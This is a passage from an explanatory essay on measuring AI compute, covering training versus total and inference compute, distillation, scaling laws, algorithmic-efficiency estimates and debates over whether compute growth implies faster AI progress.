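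This calculation is the same as Carey's, but with higher initial spending and a lower growth rate. If compute grows fourfold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation as the year before, spending rises by a factor of 2.7 a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of current annual world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is possible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy. If spending levels off instead, the stock of computing power would still grow for some years, because companies would keep adding chips and each new generation would provide more computation for the same money.

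## Whether the largest training run is the right thing to count

Amodei and Hernandez counted the compute used to train a single model. They expected it to track the power of the best models more closely than the speed of one chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre would. They reasoned that developers could not use all their chips on one model, because hardware and training methods limited how many chips could usefully share a run. They therefore warned that compute per model "differs greatly from total bulk compute". A company that doubled its data centres in 2015 might still have trained models no larger than before.

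That is a good reason to ignore data-centre capacity, but it doesn't show that the compute used to train a model tracks how powerful the model is. The chart couldn't show this either, because its systems performed different tasks. AlphaGo Zero took about 24 times as much compute as Google's translation system, but nobody can say which was more powerful. This could be tested only once most leading developers were building language models and scoring them on the same tests.

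The reason has also weakened since 2018. Developers can now train one model on tens of thousands of chips, and how many they use depends largely on what else they want to use the chips for.

### What else there is to count

At least five quantities go by the name of "compute" in discussions of AI progress.

| Quantity | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The run that produced a released model | AlphaGo Zero, about 1,860 petaflop/s-days |
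| Experimental compute | Trial runs, failed runs, generated data, models never released | OpenAI in 2024, about $4.5 billion |
| Inference compute | Running finished models for users | OpenAI in 2024, about $2 billion |
| Total compute | Everything a developer uses | OpenAI at the end of 2025, about 1.7 million H100 equivalents |
| A typical researcher's compute | What one person or small team can use | Adam, 2014, under 0.0007 petaflop/s-days |

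Adam is a method for adjusting a network's parameters that became standard in the field. The experiments that introduced it used less than a hundredth as much compute as VGG, a large image network from the same year. OpenAI's appendix also lists the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate new data. It used less than a thousandth of AlexNet's compute, although it came out a year later. The 300,000-fold rise in the largest runs is therefore very weak evidence of how much compute most researchers used or needed.

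### The games behind AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, the largest system on the 2018 chart, shows that it can be hard to say what counts as part of a training run. It used look-ahead search to play games against itself, in batches of 25,000, and learned from those games. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, puts the total at 29 million games over 40 days.

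Playing a game is inference, since the network's parameters don't change while it plays. If the games account for the whole 250-fold gap between OpenAI's figure and Epoch AI's, they took more than 99% of the compute.

It seems right to count the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself, because without them the network would have had nothing to learn from. But counting them makes the figure hard to compare with GPT-3's, because people had already written GPT-3's training text, which took none of OpenAI's compute. Thousands of games can also run on separate machines, so the limits on parallelism that justified counting single runs hardly applied, and AlphaGo Zero's figure is the closest on the chart to a measure of bulk compute.

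This case used to be unusual, but the same question now applies to most leading language models, because reinforcement learning trains them on answers they generate themselves.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

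Epoch AI's explanation is about post-training, the stages of training that follow pretraining. Until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then researchers found reinforcement learning methods that taught models to reason at length before answering, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. If pretraining takes 100 units of compute and post-training takes 1, tripling post-training takes 2 extra units, while tripling pretraining takes 200.

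By Epoch AI's rough estimate, the new methods could match a model's performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In its illustration, a developer replaces $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training with $20 million and $2 million. (These are round numbers. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 really cost a little less than the $500 million or so it estimates for Grok 4.)

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. But post-training takes a lot of trial and error, and each trial takes more compute on a larger model, because the model has to write many practice answers. Post-training also needs good practice problems, which take time to make. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose not to wait.

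Chips were also in short supply. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have used around half of them for three months. He called that "pretty irresponsible" for a company that also needed them to serve users and run experiments.

Labs could not keep scaling up post-training for long without adding much to total compute. Epoch AI cites one estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months. Tripling it from there would double the total. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, and it seems to have been right. Its estimates of GPT-4.5's hardware and training time imply about 1 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP if the chips ran at a third of their rated 16-bit speed, while Parekh's figure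 for GPT-6 Astra is just under 10^27.

This reversal was part of a pattern, which matters because a single exception would not refute a claim about correlation. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, the record for training compute rose about 24-fold, but most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute and didn't clearly beat its rivals, and Transformer reported much the same of Grok 4, which held the record. Between 2023 and 2025, knowing who had done the largest training run was a poor guide to who had the best model.

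### Models trained on other models

A developer can also make a small model stronger by training it on the output of a larger one, which is called distillation. Counting only the small model's own training run then leaves out much of the compute used to produce it.

The usual formulas show how much. Suppose a large model with N₁ active parameters writes D tokens, and a small model with N₂ active parameters trains on them once. Writing the tokens takes about 2N₁D operations and training on them takes about 6N₂D, so

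writing ÷ training = N₁ / (3N₂)

If a large model generates the training data for a small one and is more than three times its size, generating the data takes more compute than training on it. At ten times the size, it takes 3.3 times as much. Real training sets mix generated text with human text, which lowers the ratio, but these figures leave out the compute used to train the large model.

When a small model is trained on another model's output, there is no fully satisfactory way to count the compute that went into producing that output. Adding all of it to the small model's total would count it again for every other model trained on the same output. Leaving it out would greatly understate the compute a developer starting from nothing would need to build the small model.

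The larger model from which a developer distills may belong to another company. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese developer MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Compute estimates for MiniMax's models include none of the compute used to develop Claude. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, list distillation among the ways to get around laws that use training compute to identify potentially dangerous models.

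### Where a developer's compute goes

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which about $5 billion went on research and development and about $2 billion on inference. The figures come from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September of that year, so they include a projection for the last quarter. The documents listed three items:

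- $3 billion for training
- $1.8 billion for inference
- $1 billion for research, as one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years"

Epoch AI assumed that "multiple" meant two, which makes the research spending $2 billion. It could not tell how OpenAI separated research from training, so it added the two amounts together.

It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. The most expensive was GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI thinks ran on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million. Denain and Wu estimate that all the final runs together cost about $500 million, or 9.6% of research and development spending. The rest of that spending went to experiments, generated data, basic research and models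 that OpenAI never released.

The conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumptions. If OpenAI spread its research costs over four years instead of two, the share falls to about 7%. If GPT-4.5 was at the top of all three ranges, it cost $1.2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. If utilisation during experiments were half that of final runs, final runs would account for about 18% of operations.

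Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, which published their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs made up 12.3% of research and development compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The share might be higher at companies that can copy what the leaders have already worked out. MiniMax's figure fits that, but it depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, whose cost they could place only between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share is at least about 12%.

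In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of five developers' total compute at the end of 2025. The estimates, in H100 equivalents, cover research, training and inference.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google's chips, less other uses |
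| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | A leaked OpenAI memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta's chips, less other uses |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Its known data centres |

An H100 equivalent measures rated speed, so a chip that can do 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100 counts as 2.3. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies also use AI chips for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers. It is also debatable whether to include the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI thinks including them could add up to about 25% to OpenAI's total.

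A company's total compute can grow while its largest training run shrinks. OpenAI's total compute rose about 4.5-fold during 2025, faster than the industry as a whole, but its new flagship, GPT-5, had a smaller training run than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5. Counting only the flagship's training run would therefore wrongly suggest that OpenAI was scaling down.

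### More compute for each answer

A developer can also improve a model's answers after training by using more compute on each one. A reasoning model does this by writing a long chain of intermediate steps, which lets it break up the problem and catch its own mistakes. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so a chain ten times as long takes about ten times the compute.

AlphaGo Zero is a clear example of the effect. According to Forethought's essay, the finished network was rated 3,055 without search, about the level of a human professional. With search, it reached 5,185, far above any human. On that scale, a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games for every one it loses.

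For language models, Ord suggests a rule of thumb that adds the two kinds of compute in orders of magnitude:

effective increase = increase in pretraining + 0.7 × increase in inference

Using 10,000 times as much inference would improve a model as much as training it with about 600 times the compute (2.8 orders of magnitude).

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) looked for this trade-off in benchmark results. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models needed about 111,300 tokens to reach a score of 70%, while models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, but 1.6 million is only about 14 times 111,300, or 1.16 orders of magnitude.

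The difference in operations is probably smaller still, because a model trained with ten times the compute usually has more parameters, so each token takes more operations. If developers divide the extra compute evenly between model size and data, the larger model has about 3.2 times as many parameters, and the smaller model needs only about 4.6 times as many operations to match it. The comparison is rough, since it averages the top models in each group without controlling for release date or training method.

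The substitution has limits. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores level off after a certain number of tokens, and that models with more training compute score higher with the same number of tokens. The trade-off also varies by task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as the smaller gpt-oss-20b. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token, but on a test of using tools to help customers, the smaller model gained more.

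Models can improve without any rise in a trend drawn from training compute alone, as many did after 2024. A single point on the chart can also stand for a wide range of performance, because a model's performance now depends on how much compute the user pays for.

Heavy use also changes how developers spend training compute. Over its lifetime, a model uses roughly

6ND + post-training + 2N × answers × tokens per answer

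With Ord's round numbers for a GPT-4-class model (10^12 parameters, 10^13 training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer), total inference compute exceeds pretraining compute after 30 billion answers. A service with a billion users would reach that point after 30 answers per user, or three if the answers were ten times as long.

Smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers have good reason to train a smaller model on more text than would give the best performance for the training compute. Ruiloba Portilla finds that model size has been halving about every 15 months relative to the size that would perform best for the same training compute. Some of the growth in training compute has therefore gone toward making answers cheaper rather than better.

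### What the largest run is still good for

The main advantage of training compute as a measure is that outsiders can estimate it. Researchers can use published descriptions to estimate the compute used to train the perceptron of 1959, and compare it with GPT-3's in the same unit. Total compute has no comparable record. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI start in 2023 and rest on power figures that no other leading developer has disclosed. The split between final runs and experiments is known for only three companies. Estimates of training compute for closed models have become much less reliable, but they are still more reliable than the alternatives.

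The largest run also shows how large a training run a developer can manage. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute to train it. OpenAI had to train across several clusters and change parts of the software it had used for GPT-4. He said the next tenfold increase would need fault tolerance, the ability to keep going when parts fail. Running separate experiments on the same number of chips would not show that a company had solved these problems.

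Which quantity to use depends on the question.

| Question | What to look at |
|---|---|
| How large a run can a developer manage? | Its largest training run |
| What would it cost to repeat a known method? | The final run, plus the cost of any generated data |
| How much research can a developer do? | Its research and development compute |
| How many people can its models serve? | Its inference compute |
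| How capable is a model? | Its test results, at a stated amount of compute per answer |
| What can an ordinary researcher try? | The compute available to that researcher |

Even inference compute is an imperfect measure of how much work models can do. Epoch AI found that in one year, global capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while the rated 8-bit computing power of the world's chips grew 2.6-fold.

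The compute used in the largest known training run only about doubled between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra. Over a similar period, the leading developers were buying far more compute, with spending growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to You (2026), in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A slowdown in the largest runs is therefore weak evidence that developers are running out of compute or doing less research with it.

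## How much of AI progress comes from compute

The 2018 chart could not show whether more training compute makes AI systems more capable. Two years later, "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", by Kaplan, Amodei and eight colleagues, measured the relationship for language models and found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute grows. Researchers call a formula fitted to such a relationship a scaling law.

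### Scaling laws

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its error on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. Its loss is the average error over a long text. A model that always split its probability equally among 16 tokens, one of them correct, would have a loss of ln 16, or about 2.8.

In its simplest form, the scaling law is

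L = E + k / C^a

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, and E, k and a are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, L − E, is the reducible error. It follows a power law, so multiplying compute by a given factor always removes the same fraction of it.

Halving the reducible error requires multiplying compute by 2^(1/a), so the compute needed depends heavily on the exponent a. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured an exponent of 0.093 on small models. They give 0.154 for experiments that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, which used different text and split it into tokens differently. The table also includes the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found.

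| Cut in error | Compute needed, a = 0.154 | a = 0.093 | a = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2× | 3.1× | 8.2× |
| 50% | 90× | 1,700× | 1 million× |
| 90% | 3 million× | 57 billion× | 10^20× |

If training compute grows fivefold a year, halving the error takes 2.8 years with the largest exponent, 4.6 years with the middle one and 8.6 years with the smallest.

Toby Ord made the million-fold figure well known. In *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in May 2025, he called it "quite bad scaling". He said academic computer scientists would have seen that good results needed a larger experiment than any department had ever run and looked for another approach, while the people who believed in scaling saw that a company could afford the experiment.

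Ord's figure and the 90-fold figure may describe nearly the same curve, even though they seem to contradict each other. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the whole loss, with no floor. If the loss is 2.8 and the floor is 1.9, the value that Gundlach and colleagues use, only 0.9 of the loss can shrink. If that part falls with an exponent of 0.154, the total falls at first with an exponent of about 0.154 × 0.9 / 2.8, which is 0.05. No amount of compute would halve the total, because half of 2.8 is 1.4, which is below the floor.

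On either version, more compute predictably lowers loss, and this has held over many orders of magnitude. This relationship is only an empirical regularity, and it assumes that the developer has enough good text to train on. Ord thinks high-quality text was running short by 2024.

### Lower error and useful ability

Users care more about what a language model can do than about its loss. By Ord's account, GPT-3 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 took about 70 times as much again. With an exponent of 0.05, each step cuts the loss by only 19%. Yet GPT-3 felt "worlds away" from GPT-2, and users noticed the step to GPT-4 too. Ord concludes that ability, as people experience it, has scaled rather well with compute even though the loss has not.

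A small change in error can make a big difference on long tasks. If a task has 100 steps and every step has to be right, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the task 0.6% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes it 37% of the time. The loss averages over every token, including the many easy ones, so a large improvement on a few hard tokens barely lowers it.

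Lower loss can also make a model less useful than people hoped. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with about ten times the compute of GPT-4. On the two larger exponents, that should have cut the reducible error by 19% to 30%. Ord recounts press reports that OpenAI was disappointed and that the model was worse than expected at quite a few things. Those reports were about the model's usefulness, so they are no evidence that the scaling law for loss failed.

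Developers can also make a model more useful without improving its predictions. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of instruction tuning, in which developers further train a pretrained model on sample requests and good responses. This changes what the model is good for but does not make pretraining more efficient.

The claim that more compute predictably improves performance is well supported for loss, but much less so for any particular ability. A developer can often predict what loss a training run will reach, but not whether the model will be able to debug a program. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) reviews attempts to forecast which abilities appear at which scale and finds that their record is poor, despite a large literature.

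### Holding performance fixed

Training compute grew enormously after 2012, but methods also improved, so compute accounts for only part of the progress. To separate the two, researchers choose a level of performance and measure how much compute it takes to reach it as methods improve. A new method that needs half the compute has the same effect as doubling the compute available.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition. Their target was the performance of AlexNet, whose top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For each of about a dozen later networks, mostly in existing open-source versions, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images the network had to process in training before it matched AlexNet.

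By 2019 the best network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It took about four passes through the images instead of 90, and half as many operations in each pass. On average, the compute needed halved every 16 months. Over the same period Moore's law would have made the hardware 11 times as efficient.

Some of the measured gain depends on choices that have little to do with progress. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. For the later networks, Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that sets how strongly each batch of images changes the parameters. This often improved the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four, equivalent to 16 to 32 months of progress at the rate they found. Neither choice changes the conclusion that the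 gain was large.

Hernandez and Brown then combined this with the 2018 analysis. The largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold by 2018, and the best image network of that year was 25 times as efficient as AlexNet. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in what they call effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, about 80% of that rise comes from extra hardware and time, and 20% from better methods. The calculation is rough, because the compute figure comes from a program that plays Go and the efficiency figure from programs that recognise photographs.

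More fundamentally, this method measures only how much less compute an old ability now takes. It leaves out abilities that no earlier system had, however much compute it used. Hernandez and Brown thought new abilities were probably the larger part of progress.

### The estimate for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used statistics in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* because they could not retrain a decade of language models. They combined published results on three standard text collections with their own tests of 25 models. This gave them a dataset of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known loss, date, number of parameters and amount of training text.

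They fitted a scaling law modified so that a model's parameters and training text count for more the later the model was published, by a factor that grows exponentially with time. The growth rate that best fits the data is the rate of algorithmic progress. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and judged each by how well it predicted the loss of models left out of the fit.

In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months. The 95% range is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which is wider than it looks because the gains compound. Over nine years, halving every 14.3 months would make methods about 190 times as efficient, while halving every 4.5 months would make them about 17 million times as efficient.

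In an illustration covering 2014 to 2023, Ho and colleagues put the gain from better methods at 22,000-fold and the growth in actual compute at about a million-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, compute contributed 58% of that rise, or "slightly under two-thirds" in their words. With the same growth in compute, its share ranges from 45% to 73% across the 95% range for the gain from methods.

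Epoch AI, where most of the team worked, said in its 2024 update that about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over a decade came from scale. This figure appears to be based on the same research rather than a second measurement. It also describes performance rather than effective compute, and scale may not account for the same share of both.

Ho and colleagues separately estimated how much each factor contributed to the improvement in performance. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over all the orders in which you could add the factors. They attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement to compute, including the use of more training text. Between a 2012 network and GPT-3, for instance, they attributed 81% of the improvement to scale and 19% to better methods.

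They acknowledged that new methods and bigger models tended to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The fit also can't distinguish better training text from better methods, so it counts both as methods. The 22,000-fold gain is extrapolated from a growth rate, not observed directly in their data. Gundlach and colleagues cite a later analysis by Whitfill, which argues that correcting for the link between model size and measured efficiency may reduce the estimate about tenfold. That correction would raise compute's share only from 58% to 64%.

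### Gains that grow with scale

All these calculations assume that better methods reduce compute by the same factor for models of every size, so an improvement that halves the compute for a small model should also halve it for a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption.

They began with a small modern transformer and put older components back, one at a time, to see how much more compute it needed. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Compared with an LSTM, the standard kind of network before the transformer, all the improvements they tested together gave a 7.9-fold gain at small scale. Multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding estimates from other papers for better training text, better tokens and mixtures of experts brings the total to about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is nearly 300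 times larger.

Next they trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating both trends to the larger training runs of 2017 gives a ratio of 77. By contrast, a modern transformer and one with most of its post-2017 improvements removed had nearly the same scaling exponent, so those improvements seem to help small and large models about equally.

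The other gain that grew with scale came from dividing compute better between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most of their extra compute into bigger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that developers should increase model size and the amount of training text in equal proportion. Following the old advice wasted little compute at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had tested, but more as models grew. For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that it required 3.7 times as much compute, within the range of two to four that Ho and colleagues had calculated.

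The switch to transformers, the new budgeting rule and the smaller improvements together give a 3,360-fold gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical scale in 2023. The first two account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

The 3,360 figure is also an extrapolation. The largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and GPT-3 is about 6,000 times larger, so a small error in the LSTM's exponent becomes a large one at that scale. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the exponents 25% wider or narrower, the two big changes still accounted for most of the gain. But researchers have spent years learning to train large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might do much better. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Ho and colleagues had also warned that older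 networks can be more efficient at small scale.

If the gains from a new method grow with scale, credit for progress cannot be cleanly divided between compute and algorithms. In an example with invented numbers, a developer moves from an old method at 10^18 FLOP to a new method at 10^22 FLOP. The new method multiplies effective compute by 2 at the smaller scale and by 200 at the larger. The table shows effective compute, with the starting point set to 1.

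| | 10^18 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 1 | 10,000 |
| New method | 2 | 2,000,000 |

The share of credit that better methods get depends on whether the developer adopts the new method or buys the bigger computer first, even though the final model is the same. If the new method comes first, it doubles effective compute and the bigger computer then multiplies it by a million, so better methods get 5% of the credit on a logarithmic scale. If the bigger computer comes first, it multiplies effective compute by 10,000 and the new method then multiplies it by 200, so better methods get 37%.

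Shapley values would average over the two orders of adding the method and the computer, giving the method a factor of 20 and the computer a factor of 100,000. This divides the credit fairly but doesn't measure anything new. If the method had given a factor of 20 at both scales, the order would not have mattered and its share would also have been 20.

Real figures are just as ambiguous. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates imply that methods became about 2.1 times as efficient each year from 2012 to 2023, while the compute used for notable models grew 4.1 times a year. By these figures, compute accounts for about 66% of the growth in effective compute, close to the usual estimate of two-thirds. But most of the efficiency gain appeared only because the models got bigger. If you credit all the scale-dependent gains to compute, its share rises to 96%. That is an upper limit, since the transformer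 would have helped somewhat even at the old scale.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose a series of mixture-of-experts transformers differ only in that each is trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency grows 63% a year relative to an LSTM, even though the algorithm hasn't changed, but stays constant at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters for recent estimates. Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the distortion is small if companies compare each model with the one before it. In his example, again with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient.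 If the company runs the new methods at the 2025 scale, the old ones need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match them, so the new methods are 2.5 times as efficient.

The difference is modest because compute only tripled between the two models. It is much larger in a comparison that covers a decade, such as the one by Ho and colleagues. Davidson is guessing at how companies measure their progress, though, and asks them to publish the figures that would resolve the question.

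Slower growth in compute could therefore slow algorithmic progress as well. Developers would gain less from their existing methods and might overlook new ones that look useless in small experiments but work well in large ones.

### Compute as a proxy for ability

Hooker objects to using training compute as a stand-in for what a model can do, especially in laws that apply stricter rules above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. She accepts that scaling has been the least risky way to get better results, but points out that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B. Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5% as many parameters. On a public leaderboard of open models, a growing number of models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size.

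She gives several reasons. Removing duplicates and low-quality text from the training data lets a developer reach the same performance with less training. Instruction tuning adds a lot of ability for little compute. Using more compute when a model runs can improve its answers without changing its training compute.

Her examples compare parameter counts, however, and a small model can take a lot of compute if it trains on enough text. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon 180B's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND formula, Llama-3 8B took 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon 180B took 3.8 × 10^24, so Falcon took only about five times as much compute with 22 times as many parameters.

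Llama-3 came out seven months after Falcon. At Ho and colleagues' rate of progress, those seven months account for a factor of less than two in the remaining gap. The rest must come from other differences, such as better text or tuning. The comparison therefore supports Hooker's point, but less strongly than the parameter counts suggest. A developer with good data and methods can beat one that used several times as much compute.

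In its 2024 update, Epoch AI takes the opposite view, calling compute "the best predictor of broad AI capabilities we have". The update doesn't test this claim, but the figures above suggest why it could be true. GPT-4 took about 5,000 times as much compute as GPT-2. By Ho and colleagues' estimate, methods improved by a factor of perhaps 50 to 60 in the four years between the two models, so better methods alone could not have made up for the difference in compute.

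Much of the disagreement is about which models to compare. Over many orders of magnitude, compute outweighs most other differences between developers. But rival models from the same year often differ in compute by less than a factor of ten, so data and tuning can easily determine which performs better. Hooker's criticism is therefore strongest when applied to legal thresholds, which have to separate models trained with similar amounts of compute. It matters less for the argument from the 2018 analysis, which concerned 300,000-fold growth.

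### What Google DeepMind credited for Gemini 4 Argon

Leading developers rarely explain why a new model is better than the last, but Google DeepMind gave a partial answer in October 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model, concludes that AI had caused "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's own research, although it had automated some parts of the work.

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google DeepMind attributed Argon's above-trend score on the company's internal capability index to more compute and more organisational investment. The company also found that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

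This is direct testimony from a leading developer that compute still matters at the frontier, but it is of limited use because the developer names two causes without saying how much each contributed. The developer also doesn't say whether the extra compute went into training Argon itself or into the experiments that preceded it.

The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different emphasis in late November, when he told the Financial Times that AI systems helping to improve their successors were a major factor in the Gemini 4 models' gains (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). By then Google had released four versions in five weeks. The two accounts are compatible if AI was already doing useful research in October without yet speeding up the whole process, or if things changed over those weeks. Even with both accounts, outsiders have little idea how much of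 the gain came from compute.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that training compute explains even less of the progress there. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was accelerating research at the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration. Bigger training runs are an unlikely explanation, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models were well below the record for training compute.

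Even if AI systems found better training methods, the resulting progress would still depend on compute, because those systems run on chips too. Estimates of a model's training compute leave out the operations they use.

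## Whether fast compute growth means powerful AI sooner

Learning that training compute has been growing faster than you thought can be a reason to expect powerful AI later rather than sooner. This is true even if more compute does make AI systems more capable, as the scaling laws suggest.

### Two readings of one chart

In 2018 most people read OpenAI's chart optimistically, in the sense that they expected capable AI soon, though many of them also thought it dangerous. They reasoned that compute drives progress and had been growing about tenfold a year, much faster than Moore's law, so systems far beyond the current ones might be closer than anyone had assumed. In the abstract of a September 2018 talk, *OpenAI and the path toward safe AGI*, Brockman attributed OpenAI's recent results in robotics, language and the video game Dota 2 to simple ideas combined with large amounts of computation,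 and linked them to the 3.5-month doubling in compute. He had told Congress that June that AGI meant highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

In December 2018 Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew the opposite conclusion. The chart changed people's estimates of how much compute systems such as AlphaGo Zero had used, but not how capable those systems were. If progress since AlexNet had taken a 300,000-fold rise in compute, rather than the much smaller rise people had assumed, then each doubling had produced less progress than they thought. Faster growth is also harder to sustain, as Carey's cost calculation had shown. Garfinkel concluded that, unless something major changed, progress would slow fairly soon and people would be "underwhelmed by how far along we are when the slowdown hits".

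Garfinkel considered this roughly the default reading, because people interpret rising inputs that way in other fields. Drug researchers call the pattern Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). Research spending has grown exponentially and the tools for finding drugs have become much more powerful, yet progress in developing new drugs has only been steady. The industry treats this as a problem rather than a sign that many cures are coming. Garfinkel also cited a 2018 economics paper by Bloom and colleagues, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", which reaches similarly pessimistic conclusions about agriculture and chip manufacturing. He argued that anyone who wants to treat AI differently should give clear and compelling reasons.

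The comparison shows that rising inputs alone are not evidence of faster progress to come, but it is less convincing as a forecast. Chip manufacturers needed more and more research for each doubling of transistors, but they kept paying for it, and the doublings continued for decades. Falling returns slow a field down only when its inputs stop growing fast enough to make up for them. In 2018 the largest AI training runs used hardware costing a few million dollars, so spending could still grow a lot.

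### Which term to revise

A March 2019 reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *On AI and Compute*, puts the dispute into a simple relation:

capability = compute × algorithms

"Algorithms" here means how much capability a system gets from each unit of compute. If compute is higher than people believed, their estimate of at least one other term must change too. On the optimistic reading, the estimate of capability should rise, with algorithms unchanged. Garfinkel instead keeps the estimate of capability and lowers the one for algorithms.

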